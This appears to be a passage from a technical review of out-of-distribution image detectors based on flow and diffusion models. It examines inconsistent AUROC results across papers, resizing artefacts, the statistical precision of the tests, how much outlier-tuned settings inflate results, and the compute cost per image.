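One difference is how the papers weight the noise levels. Heng and colleagues used the standard ELBO, while Goodier and Campbell averaged absolute errors and gave heavy noise more weight than light noise. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose a familiar image has a loss of 5 at low noise and 1 at high noise, and an unfamiliar one has losses of 3 and 2. With equal weights, the familiar image has the higher total, 6 against 5, but with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 it has the lower total, 4 against 4.5.

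That can't explain the 0.941, though. Goodier and Campbell's loss curves are higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at every noise level, so CIFAR-10 would have the higher weighted loss under any positive weighting.

A reversed sign would explain the paper's loss results. The CCLR, their corrected score, is high for familiar images, while the loss should be low for them. If they evaluated both as though high meant familiar, the loss results would come out backwards. Reversing the sign gives 0.059 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.216 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 and 0.240 for diffusion likelihoods on the same two pairs. Two matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the reversed sign is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the CCLR improved the CIFAR-10 result from 0.059 to 0.964, a much larger gain than the paper reports.

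The 0.545 in the last column has a different problem. Shoushtari and colleagues, who first published it, calculated the NLL with the same OpenAI code as Heng and colleagues. The two sets of results hardly resemble each other:

| Task | NLL, 2024 | NLL, 2026 table | Corrected, 2024 | Corrected, 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.080 | 0.625 |
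| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.105 | 0.753 | 0.972 | 0.755 |

Noisy estimates would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, but they shouldn't raise it from 0.105 to 0.753. The corrected results are even harder to explain. Subtracting the compressed length drastically improved some of the 2024 results and drastically worsened others, but in the 2026 table it changed the AUROC by at most 0.020 on each of the twelve tasks.

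Mismatched units could explain this. An image with an NLL of 3.4 bits per dimension has a total NLL of about 10,400 bits, so subtracting a compressed length of 4.1 bits per dimension from that total changes almost nothing. The networks may also have been a poor fit for the code. The diffusion models in the 2026 comparison use the EDM training framework and take the noise's standard deviation as input, whereas OpenAI's models take a step number. Neither explanation is confirmed. Until someone finds the cause, these two rows are weak evidence about diffusion likelihoods, especially since Kamkari and colleagues agree with the 2024 figures.

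### Scoring one side or both

Papers also differ in whether they flag only unlikely images or unusually likely ones too. The effect on the AUROC is predictable if the NLLs of the two datasets follow bell curves of equal width. Let $a$ be the AUROC of the ordinary one-sided score, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the NLLs of an OOD and an ID image, measured from the ID average. The two-sided score ranks the pair correctly when $|X| > |Y|$, which is the same as

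$$(X-Y)(X+Y) > 0.$$

The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability $a$. Their product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{two-sided}} = a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

The formula closely matches the measurements on Glow by Morningstar and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the one-sided score had an AUROC of 0.064. The formula predicts 0.880 for the two-sided score, and they measured 0.870. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the one-sided AUROC was 0.914, and for the two-sided score the formula predicts 0.843 and they measured 0.848. A paper could report a likelihood with a one-sided AUROC of 0.059 as 0.059, as 0.941 with the sign reversed, or as about 0.89 with a two-sided score.

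Applying the formula in reverse to the typicality test's 0.714 in the 2026 table gives a one-sided AUROC of about 0.17 for that Glow, while other groups measured 0.064 to 0.083. Resizing can't explain the gap on this pair, so Shoushtari and colleagues probably had a Glow that behaved differently from the earlier ones. Differences in training or in how the pixel values were fed in could explain this.

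### The averages move too

Eight detectors appear in both the 2024 and the 2026 tables. These are their averages over the eight shared far tasks, with the task that changed most for each:

| Detector | 2024 | 2026 | Change | Largest change on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE on Glow | 0.972 | 0.754 | −0.218 | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, 0.995 to 0.456 |
| DiffPath (CelebA model) | 0.959 | 0.846 | −0.113 | SVHN vs CelebA, 0.979 to 0.328 |
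| Typicality test on Glow | 0.868 | 0.775 | −0.093 | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, 0.848 to 0.469 |
| LMD | 0.901 | 0.843 | −0.058 | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, 0.557 to 0.834 |
| Diffusion NLL | 0.669 | 0.626 | −0.043 | CelebA vs SVHN, 0.105 to 0.753 |
| WAIC on Glow | 0.610 | 0.761 | +0.151 | CelebA vs SVHN, 0.139 to 0.793 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.768 | 0.920 | +0.152 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, 0.390 to 0.944 |
| Complexity-corrected diffusion NLL | 0.452 | 0.621 | +0.169 | SVHN vs CelebA, 0.028 to 0.625 |

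An average can hide most of the disagreement between papers. The diffusion NLL's average moved by only 0.04 because large gains on some tasks cancelled large losses on others.

Seven of the eight largest changes involve CelebA, the only one of the four datasets in these tasks that needs shrinking, from 178 by 218 pixels to 32 by 32. DoSE lost an average of 0.286 on the five tasks with CelebA and 0.105 on the three without it.

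The raw likelihood helps to separate the effect of the images from that of the detector, because it involves no detector design at all. Three groups trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and reported it for both SVHN and CelebA:

| Group | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.756 |
| Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.621 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.914 |

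The two groups' results agree to within 0.02 on SVHN but differ by almost 0.3 on CelebA, most likely because the groups shrank the faces differently. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives a smooth image, to which a flow assigns a high likelihood. Keeping only every sixth pixel gives a jagged image, to which it assigns a low one. Cropping to the face or squashing the whole picture into a square also changes the result. Shoushtari and colleagues say that they resized all images to 32 by 32 but not how. Some of DoSE's fall from 0.972 to 0.754 may therefore come from differences in image preparation.

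DiffPath's average falls largely because of one task, SVHN vs CelebA. Without that task, it drops only from 0.956 to 0.920. The 2024 and 2026 versions both use a diffusion model trained on CelebA, but Heng and colleagues trained the 2024 model in the style of OpenAI's improved diffusion models, while the 2026 comparison uses EDM.

DiffPath's score on some tasks is sensitive to the model it uses. When Heng and colleagues swapped in models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or ImageNet, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN ranged from 0.742 to 0.939. But on SVHN vs CelebA, all four of their models scored between 0.961 and 0.994, so the training images alone probably don't explain the 0.328. The EDM framework, the prepared faces and the fitted density remain possible causes.

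DDPM-OOD's rise is also concentrated in two tasks, which account for three quarters of it. In both, SVHN is the unfamiliar set, and the familiar set is either CIFAR-10 or CelebA. Likelihoods and pixel errors tend to invert on these tasks.

### When resizing gives the answer away

Heng and colleagues found a resizing problem in their own experiments. Their ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have to be enlarged to fit it, while CelebA and Textures images have to be shrunk. Enlarging an image blurs it because the added pixels are interpolated from the pixels around them.

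If a row of three pixels has values 10, 50 and 30, doubling its resolution by linear interpolation gives 10, 30, 50, 40, 30. The inserted values, 30 and 40, are averages of their neighbours and add no information. In a full image enlarged this way, about three quarters of the pixels are interpolated. A detector that responds to fine detail can therefore separate enlarged images from shrunken ones regardless of what they show.

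Their remedy is to shrink the larger images to the smaller dataset's size first, and then enlarge both sets together. These are DiffPath's results on the seven tasks where only one dataset had been enlarged:

| Task | Only one set enlarged | Both treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| SVHN vs Textures | 1.000 | 0.969 |
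| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.981 |

After the correction, the detector's score on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA fell from nearly perfect to chance. Its average over all twelve tasks fell from 0.942 to 0.850. Over the eight shared far tasks, its average fell from about 0.97 to 0.856, and the uncorrected score would have tied with DoSE and MSMA for the best result in the 2024 table. Scores on the four tasks among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN didn't change, because those images all start at the same size.

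This artefact can't explain the disagreements over Glow, because Glow takes 32 by 32 images in these tests and the images don't need enlarging. The artefact could matter in other benchmarks, where the images are larger and their original sizes vary more.

### Does resizing explain DiffPath on TinyImageNet?

Javid and colleagues report near-shift scores of 0.993 and 0.995 for DiffPath on TinyImageNet. The original DiffPath paper implies a score of only about 0.63 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and equal resizing.

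Several things suggest that the two scores are an artefact. They are almost the same whichever CIFAR dataset is the ID set, and they are close to the 0.998 to 1.000 that unequal resizing produced. TinyImageNet images start at 64 by 64 pixels, so only one of the two datasets in each comparison needed resizing. DiffPath's scores also differ widely between two collections of scene photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it gets 0.911 on iSUN and 0.618 on LSUN, which suggests that it reacts to something other than the content of the photographs.

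But the blur that Heng and colleagues describe comes from enlarging images, and the images in this experiment were supposed to end up at 32 by 32. TinyImageNet would have been shrunk and CIFAR-10 left at its original size, which is correct by their rule. Shrinking alone doesn't seem to make images easy to detect either, since DiffPath scores only 0.780 on Textures, which also needs shrinking.

So enlargement blur probably isn't the cause, unless the code enlarged the CIFAR images at a stage neither paper mentions. Something else in the preparation of TinyImageNet is more likely, perhaps the shrinking method or earlier file compression. This is an inference, and no published experiment settles it. Scoring only the TinyImageNet photographs of subjects that CIFAR-10 also contains would be a useful check. If they score as novel as the rest, DiffPath is responding to the files rather than their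 subjects.

### What 500 images can show

The 2026 results rest on 500 ID and 500 OOD test images per task. Another random sample would give a slightly different AUROC. With $n$ images on each side and an AUROC of $A$, a standard approximation for the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}{n^2}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

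$Q_1$ estimates how often two random OOD images both score higher than one ID image, and $Q_2$ estimates how often one OOD image scores higher than both of two ID images. They are needed because each image takes part in 500 comparisons, so the 250,000 comparisons are far from independent.

For $A = 0.88$ and $n = 500$, $Q_1$ is 0.786, $Q_2$ is 0.824, and the numerator is 30.4. Dividing the numerator by 250,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.011. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, EigenScore scores 0.880 and DUO scores 0.876. If their errors were independent, the standard error of this 0.004 difference would be 0.016, about four times the difference.

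Testing both detectors on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult sample lowers both scores. But the errors in their scores would need a correlation of about 0.98 for a gap of 0.004 to reach two standard errors. If the errors were independent, using all 10,000 test images from each dataset would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.0035, which is still nearly as large as the gap.

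The error depends on the AUROC:

| AUROC | Standard error with 500 images per side |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.018 |
| 0.65 | 0.017 |
| 0.75 | 0.015 |
| 0.88 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 |

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on a hard task therefore mean little, but the disagreements between papers are much larger. DoSE's drop from 0.955 to 0.752 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is more than ten standard errors, so the choice of test images can't explain it.

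The formula leaves out variation in the detector itself. Javid and colleagues ran DUO with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of its average was 0.0004 with CelebA as the ID set but 0.017 with CIFAR-100. They kept the diffusion models frozen, so these figures exclude the effect of retraining, which can be large. Ren and colleagues trained their likelihood ratio ten times and reported a standard error of 0.032 for the mean on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which implies that single runs typically differed from the mean by about 0.1. If a paper trains each model only once, readers can't tell whether a high score came from a lucky run.

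### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Naming the same datasets isn't enough. A comparison between flow and diffusion detectors would need at least the following:

- Every detector receives the same saved image files, after the same cropping, shrinking and enlarging. A written description such as "resized to 32 by 32" leaves too much open.
- Detectors that can share a trained model do so. Where one needs a flow and another a diffusion model, the experimenters train several of each on the same ID images and report the spread.
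- The authors state the units, the direction of every score, whether it is one-sided, and which version of a method they ran.
- All detectors score the same test images, preferably the full test sets, and the paper gives standard errors for the differences between them.
- Nobody uses OOD images to choose settings for one detector but not for another.

The raw likelihood would also be a good check on the whole setup. Several groups agree that a Glow or diffusion likelihood gets an AUROC between 0.06 and 0.10 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and about 0.99 with the datasets swapped. A paper that reports 0.545 and 0.635 should explain the difference before comparing anything else. Another check is to score held-out ID images against copies resized in the same way as the OOD set. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that the detector can recognise the resizing.

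OpenOOD standardizes part of the evaluation. As Heng and colleagues describe it, the benchmark specifies the ID and OOD sets for each task and groups methods by whether they use extra data or extra training. This separates detectors trained on outliers from the rest. The benchmark also gives new work a common set of published results to compare with.

Using OpenOOD does not by itself make a new generative detector's results comparable with others. Heng and colleagues compared their own DiffPath results with those OpenOOD had already reported for four classifier-based detectors, so the detectors differ in their models, training data and probably input sizes. The comparison also includes no flow detector. It gives only one average per in-distribution dataset, so a suspicious result on a single out-of-distribution dataset is easy to miss.

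## How much of the reported accuracy depends on tuning with outlier data?

Every detector has settings that its theory doesn't determine, such as the noise level or the choice of compressor. An experimenter who already has the test outliers can try several options and report the one with the highest AUROC, but someone deploying the detector can't, because the unfamiliar inputs haven't arrived yet. For three diffusion detectors, tuning with outliers raised the average AUROC on the eight far tasks by 0.01 to 0.03, though on some individual tasks the gain was as large as 0.31.

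### The best setting for each task

SCOPED computes its statistic at chosen noise levels, and Barkley and colleagues report how ten different levels perform on nine tasks. These are the results for three of the levels with CIFAR-10 as the ID set:

| Noise level | vs SVHN | vs CelebA | vs CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 | 0.666 |
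| 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 | 0.700 |
| Best for each task | 0.964 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.872 |

The average in the last row is 0.099 higher than that of level 1, the best single level on these tasks. No deployed detector could reach it, because it would have to use level 200 for house numbers and level 1 for faces before knowing which it had been given. Level 200 works on house numbers but inverts the ranking of faces, so choosing it for its results on house numbers would be a serious mistake.

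Using level 300 for all nine tasks gives an average of 0.884. Picking the best level for each ID set raises the average to 0.911, and picking the best level for each task raises it to 0.944. Whoever deploys the detector knows the ID set, so 0.911 is possible in principle, but they would still need a way to find the best levels without outliers. The further gain of 0.033 from picking a level for each task depends on knowing which outliers will appear.

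Chance can inflate the result further. Suppose ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.65, and the experimenter tests each on 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which gives a standard error of 0.017. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would exceed 0.65 by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.026. Because the settings share test images, their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. Choosing the setting on one sample of outliers and testing on another removes this inflation. But if both samples come from the same dataset, the detector still benefits from being tuned to that kind of outlier.

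### Settings of the flow and autoregressive detectors

The complexity correction doesn't specify which compressor to use. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues' results on SVHN, CelebA, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 average 0.744 with PNG, 0.816 with FLIF and 0.827 with JPEG2000. Choosing the best compressor for each task would raise the average to 0.867. Using whichever compressor makes the smallest file requires no outliers and nearly always selects FLIF, so the average is only 0.011 lower than with JPEG2000. The comparison table that Barkley and colleagues reproduce uses the FLIF figures throughout, so per-task tuning doesn't inflate that baseline.

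Ren and colleagues used outliers to choose the mutation rate for their likelihood ratio, but took those outliers from different data than the test outliers. This avoids fitting the rate to the test set, but it still requires some outliers, which the strict unsupervised setting rules out.

DoSE needed less tuning because Morningstar and colleagues used all their statistics. The only remaining choice is between the kernel version and the SVM version. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, each version averages about 0.975, and taking the better one on each task would give 0.984. Shoushtari and colleagues later reran DoSE using kernels and the same three Glow statistics as the original, so a different choice of statistics can't explain its much lower results in their rerun.

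### Settings of the diffusion detectors

The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio has a noise threshold that must be chosen. Of the five that Goodier and Campbell tried, half the maximum noise level was the best for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but the worst for FashionMNIST vs MNIST. The choice hardly affects the average, though, which is 0.982 with the best threshold for each pair and 0.980 with a tenth of the maximum for both.

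DiffPath's settings are harder to judge. Heng and colleagues state that an unsupervised detector must be built using only knowledge of the ID set, but they also compared candidate statistics by their AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, one of the tasks in their final table. The length of the predicted noise scored 0.856, and the length of its time derivative scored 0.965. The one-number version of DiffPath uses the time derivative.

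Barkley and colleagues say that DiffPath's settings came from a sweep on OOD benchmarks. The DiffPath paper describes a sweep over the number of Gaussians in the fitted mixture and the form of their covariance matrices, but doesn't specify which data were used to choose the settings. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has measured how much the sweep contributed to the reported accuracy.

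The choice of diffusion model probably matters more, since replacing the CelebA model with the ImageNet one lowers DiffPath's average on the eight far tasks by 0.103. Someone with SVHN as the ID set couldn't tell which model to use from the SVHN images alone.

Barkley and colleagues use the same CelebA model for SCOPED, partly because it had performed well in earlier OOD work. Outliers therefore influenced the choice of model, even though the paper selects its noise levels from ID data alone. To choose those levels, they measured how much of a noisy CIFAR-10 image's energy comes from the image rather than the noise. They chose level 1, which preserves fine detail, and level 300, where about 95 percent of the signal remains and a roughly linear decline begins.

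This rule uses no outliers, but it also allows other levels. Replacing level 300 with 200 would have lowered the average from 0.892 to 0.844, and replacing it with 400 would have lowered it to 0.874. Level 300 also has the highest average of the ten levels when used alone. The choice of level 300 may have been lucky, so this result doesn't show that the rule would lead to a good level for another diffusion model.

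Barkley and colleagues also defend SCOPED's sign factor with benchmark results. Over 25 combinations of two noise levels, the average AUROC was 0.842 with the factor and 0.810 without it. At the levels they recommend, the averages were 0.892 and 0.870. Deciding separately for each task whether to use the factor would raise the average to 0.947, slightly more than choosing the best single noise level for each task. A yes-or-no setting can therefore inflate a result as much as a sweep over ten values.

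### EigenScore's validation set

Shoushtari and colleagues define unsupervised detection as relying only on unlabelled ID samples, but their validation set contains 500 ID and 500 OOD images. The OOD images evidently come from the same dataset as the test outliers, because the chosen settings differ between tasks that share an ID set. The results therefore benefit from tuning to the right kind of outlier, though they shouldn't benefit from chance differences between settings, because the test images are separate from the validation images.

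EigenScore's tuned settings vary widely between tasks. It uses one noise level for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, a different one for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, and ten levels for SVHN vs CIFAR-100. For some tasks it takes the median over repeated noise draws, and for others it keeps every draw. With these settings, the individual results average 0.867 over twelve tasks (the paper reports 0.869). With the same settings for every task, the average is 0.834.

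The CIFAR-100 vs CelebA task accounts for more than 60 percent of that difference. EigenScore scored 0.448 on this task with the common setting and 0.700 after tuning. Tuning selected two heavy noise levels here, while the other tasks with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set all use much lighter noise.

Without outliers, nobody could find a setting that suits all the CIFAR-100 tasks, because a change that improves detection on one can weaken it on another. When Shoushtari and colleagues extended the common setting from five noise levels to ten by adding heavier noise, the AUROC rose from 0.448 to 0.589 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA (faces) but fell from 0.648 to 0.521 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (house numbers).

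Tuning also accounts for most of EigenScore's reported lead over the strongest baseline in the paper, DDPM-OOD, which averages 0.817. EigenScore leads by 0.050 when tuned for each task and by 0.017 with a common setting. The paper describes no similar tuning for the baselines.

### Choosing settings from ID data alone

DUO uses no outliers to choose the network layer at which it measures sensitivity, the noise levels, or the weight given to reconstruction error. Javid and colleagues credit GEPC with the principle of selecting settings from in-distribution data.

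To choose the layer, they take 500 ID images and make altered copies by rotating them 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipping them upside down. For each candidate layer, they measure how well its sensitivity separates the copies from the originals and average the AUROCs over the four alterations and five noise levels. They then keep the layer with the highest average. The selected layers reached average AUROCs of 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 for CelebA, 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for SVHN.

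They choose the noise levels using only the unaltered images. At each level, they divide the standard deviation of the sensitivity scores by the mean, and they keep the three levels with the smallest ratios. For example, a level where the scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 has a ratio of 0.2, while a level with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 0.1. The second level is preferred, and it gets twice the weight if both are kept.

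Stability alone is a poor guide to detection, because a score that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Heavy noise makes scores more alike by hiding the differences between images. In the experiments on larger images, with FFHQ and ImageNet as ID sets, the rule kept the three heaviest of the five candidate noise levels, so the selection depends heavily on the upper limit set for the candidates. Javid and colleagues justify this limit with their theory about heavy noise and support it with a retrospective sweep on real OOD sets.

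The altered copies also determine the weight on reconstruction error. Let $\hat\Delta_R$ and $\hat\Delta_J$ be the average increases in the reconstruction and sensitivity scores when the images are altered, in ID standard deviations, and let $\hat\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores on unaltered images. When both scores are useful on the copies, the weight on reconstruction is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\hat\Delta_R - \hat\rho\,\hat\Delta_J}{(1-\hat\rho)(\hat\Delta_R+\hat\Delta_J)}.$$

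For CIFAR-10, the three estimates are $\hat\Delta_R = 0.439$, $\hat\Delta_J = 2.629$ and $\hat\rho = -0.096$. The numerator is 0.691 and the denominator is 3.363, so reconstruction gets a weight of 0.206 and sensitivity gets 0.794.

### Do rotated images stand in for real outliers?

Rotating a photograph changes its layout but keeps its colours, contrast and smoothness. Using rotated copies as stand-ins for outliers therefore assumes that outliers will differ from ID images more in layout than in these simpler properties. Javid and colleagues say they use the copies only to find layers that respond when the structure of an ID image changes, and don't assume the copies match the eventual outliers. But the weight formula takes the size and direction of the change directly from the copies.

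Altering CIFAR-10 images raised their reconstruction score, but real images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, score lower than CIFAR-10 images, so tuning on the altered copies assumes the wrong direction for this task. The reconstruction score's AUROC here is 0.148, below the chance level of 0.5. That corresponds to a drop of about 1.5 standard deviations if both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance. DUO still got an AUROC of 0.986 because it gave reconstruction a small weight.

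The same error lowers accuracy more with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, where reconstruction gets a weight of 0.318. On SVHN, sensitivity alone reaches 0.899, and adding reconstruction lowers the score to 0.839. But on CelebA, reconstruction does better than sensitivity (0.697 compared with 0.501), so a larger weight would have helped. DUO's average would rise from 0.897 to 0.919 if each of the twelve tasks used the best of four weightings: sensitivity alone, reconstruction alone, equal weights and DUO's own weights.

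Using rotations also requires ID images that have a right way up. For microscope images of tissue or radar images of open sea, a rotated copy can be as ordinary as the original. No layer should then separate the two, so DUO would select a layer based on chance differences.

For recordings of simulated robots, Javid and colleagues had to create different stand-ins for outliers by adding noise to the robot's states or actions, shuffling the time steps, or reversing the recording. Selecting settings this way requires no examples of outliers, but someone must know which changes would make the data abnormal.

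### What one outlier dataset adds

To measure how much tuning with real outliers would help, Javid and colleagues ran a version of DUO that selects its layer and noise levels using one auxiliary OOD dataset. This dataset was CelebA for the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN models, and CIFAR-10 for the CelebA model. They kept the images used for selection separate from the test images and left the other settings unchanged.

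The average over twelve tasks rose from 0.897 to 0.920. They conclude that better selection could still improve the unsupervised detector considerably. The individual results support a narrower conclusion:

| Task | Selected from ID data | Selected with auxiliary outliers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.872 | 0.941 | +0.069 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.544 | 0.769 | +0.225 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 1.000 | +0.004 |
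| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Average of the other eight tasks | 0.918 | 0.917 | −0.002 |

In the first four tasks, the test outliers come from the same dataset as the auxiliary outliers. In the other eight, the test outliers are of a different kind, and the auxiliary images don't improve results on average. They help on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (+0.022) and hurt by the same amount on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN.

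Real outliers therefore helped DUO only when they came from the same dataset as the test outliers. Rotated and flipped copies of ID images were as useful for choosing the layer as outliers from other datasets. This is good evidence for selecting the layer with ID data, though it comes from only four diffusion models and two auxiliary datasets. A broader test would use each available outlier dataset in turn for selection and report results only on the others.

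### Does tuning change the comparison with flows?

The effect of outlier tuning on the eight far tasks is modest for all three detectors with direct measurements. The SCOPED row compares level 300 everywhere with the best single level for each task:

| Detector | All tasks, without outliers | All tasks, with outliers | Far tasks, without outliers | Far tasks, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
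| SCOPED, one noise level | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.966 |
| EigenScore | 0.834 | 0.867 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

"All tasks" means nine tasks for SCOPED and twelve for EigenScore and DUO. Outlier tuning raised all three averages more over all tasks than over the eight far tasks because it helped most on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 for SCOPED and on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA for EigenScore and DUO.

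In the 2026 table, DUO leads the best flow by 0.205 on the far tasks, and this lead doesn't depend on tuning with outliers. DUO's settings came from ID data, and the table uses EigenScore's default settings instead of the tuned ones. The lead is also far larger than any gain from tuning measured here.

Tuning matters more when detectors' scores are close. If DiffPath's sweep used the test outliers, its result in the 2024 table is probably a little too high, and without that tuning it would be further behind DoSE on the far tasks. Even with outlier tuning, EigenScore, like SCOPED, scores below DoSE's 0.972.

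Tuning may determine which diffusion detector scores highest on near shifts. EigenScore averages 0.849 over the four near tasks in its own paper, ahead of DUO's 0.835, but it falls behind DUO in the later rerun, which uses default settings. Tuning is a likely explanation but not a confirmed one, because the EigenScore paper's list of tuned settings doesn't cover the TinyImageNet tasks, where most of the difference arises.

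## What does a diffusion detector cost to run?

Most flow and autoregressive detectors need one or two network passes to score an image, while diffusion detectors need from one to 10,000. But the number of passes is a poor guide to how long scoring takes.

Javid and colleagues timed six diffusion detectors on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor for data centres, giving each detector one image at a time. The last two columns follow from their measurements:

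| Detector | Passes | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per pass | 10,000 images, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19 | 22 days |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 | 26 hours |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10 | 10 hours |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29 | 48 minutes |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 47 minutes |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9 | 25 minutes |

The last column shows how long each detector would take to score CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. LMD takes over three minutes per image because it fills in several masked copies, each over many sampling steps. DUO is 34 times faster than EigenScore, the next most accurate detector in the same paper's main benchmark. At 0.28 seconds per image, DUO is still too slow to score every frame of live video, since a camera records about eight frames in that time.

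### Why 197 passes can be as fast as 10

DiffPath's ten passes have to run one after another, because each step towards noise starts from the result of the previous one. Going by its settings, DUO uses 192 passes to measure sensitivity (32 random directions, two small changes along each, three noise levels) and five to measure reconstruction error. These passes don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run many of them together. Running them one at a time on a single 32 by 32 image would leave most of the processor idle.

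This advantage shrinks when many images are waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a processor takes 20 milliseconds to run a batch of up to 200 passes. For one image, ten steps along a path take 200 milliseconds, while 197 independent passes fit into one batch and take 20. For 200 images, the path method still takes 200 milliseconds because it can advance all of them together, but the independent passes fill 197 batches and take almost four seconds. DUO does about 20 times as many passes as DiffPath, so on a busy server it could use close to 20 times as much processor time per image. The published timings cover only one image at a time, so they don't measure this difference.

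Running passes together also takes memory. For face images of 256 by 256 pixels, Javid and colleagues reduced the number of random directions from 32 to 8 because memory limited them. DUO then needs only 53 passes, but each one processes 64 times as many pixels. The 0.28-second figure therefore applies only to small images.

GEPC runs 16 passes, eight at each of two noise levels. Each set of eight includes one pass for the noisy image and seven for its transformed copies. One of the seven transformations leaves the image unchanged, so its pass repeats the first. Skipping this repeat at both noise levels would reduce the total to 14 without changing the score.

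### Pass counts for flows and the remaining diffusion detectors

The timing table includes no flow or autoregressive model. In their own comparison tables, Heng and colleagues, Barkley and colleagues and Rouzoumka and colleagues all leave the cost column blank for detectors based on Glow. The two families can still be compared by the number of passes that each method's design requires:

| Detector | Passes for one image | Other work |
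|---|---|---|
| Typicality test on Glow | 1 | – |
| DoSE on Glow | 1 | looking up three fitted densities |
| Complexity correction on Glow or PixelCNN++ | 1 | compressing the image |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | – |
| WAIC with five Glows | 5 | – |
| Typicality test on a one-step diffusion likelihood | 1 | – |
| SCOPED | 2 | two Jacobian-vector products |
| MSMA | 10 | looking up a fitted density |
| Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR) | 600 | – |
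| Diffusion NLL from the full ELBO | 1,000 | – |

The likelihood ratio needs a second pass for its background model, and WAIC needs one for each member of the ensemble.

Passes through Glow and through a diffusion model take different amounts of computation, so these counts can't be converted directly into seconds. Glow can have more than a thousand layers, which an image must go through in order. Still, DoSE would be slower than DUO on a single image only if its one Glow pass and density lookups took more than 0.28 seconds, about ten times DiffPath's average time per pass.

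However, correcting a flow can take a lot of compute. For a small colour image, estimating the local intrinsic dimension that Kamkari and colleagues add to the likelihood takes about as much compute as 3,000 passes through the model, whether it is a flow or a diffusion model.

SCOPED needs the least compute of the newer diffusion detectors. At each of two noise levels, it runs one ordinary pass and one Jacobian-vector product, which measures how the network's output changes when the input moves in a chosen direction. Barkley and colleagues count each product as roughly one more pass, for a total of four. The two noise levels are independent, so they can run in parallel. Barkley and colleagues also say that SCOPED takes much less time than methods that follow a path, which is plausible, but the A100 comparison doesn't include SCOPED. Using a single noise level halves the compute and lowers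 the average AUROC over nine tasks by only 0.008.

The CCLR's pass count comes from Goodier and Campbell's algorithm, which first measures the loss at 100 noise levels spread over the whole range. With the threshold at a fifth of the maximum level, only about 20 of these fall below it, so the algorithm repeats the measurement five times to get about 100 losses there as well. That makes 100 + 5 × 100 = 600 passes. Each repeat also covers the levels above the threshold, but the algorithm discards those results. If the repeats measured only the levels below the threshold, the total would fall to about 200 passes.

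### Do more passes improve detection?

Several papers tested their detectors with different numbers of passes. The counts for DUO and the CCLR follow from the settings in each test:

| Detector and tasks | Passes | AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath, average of 12 tasks | 5, 10, 25, 50 | 0.929, 0.931, 0.919, 0.910 |
| GEPC, average of 9 tasks | 8, 16, 24, 32 | 0.877, 0.909, 0.898, 0.892 |
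| DUO with more directions, average of 12 tasks | 149, 197, 293 | 0.892, 0.897, 0.901 |
| DUO with more noise draws, average of 12 tasks | 197, 389, 581 | 0.897, 0.898, 0.898 |
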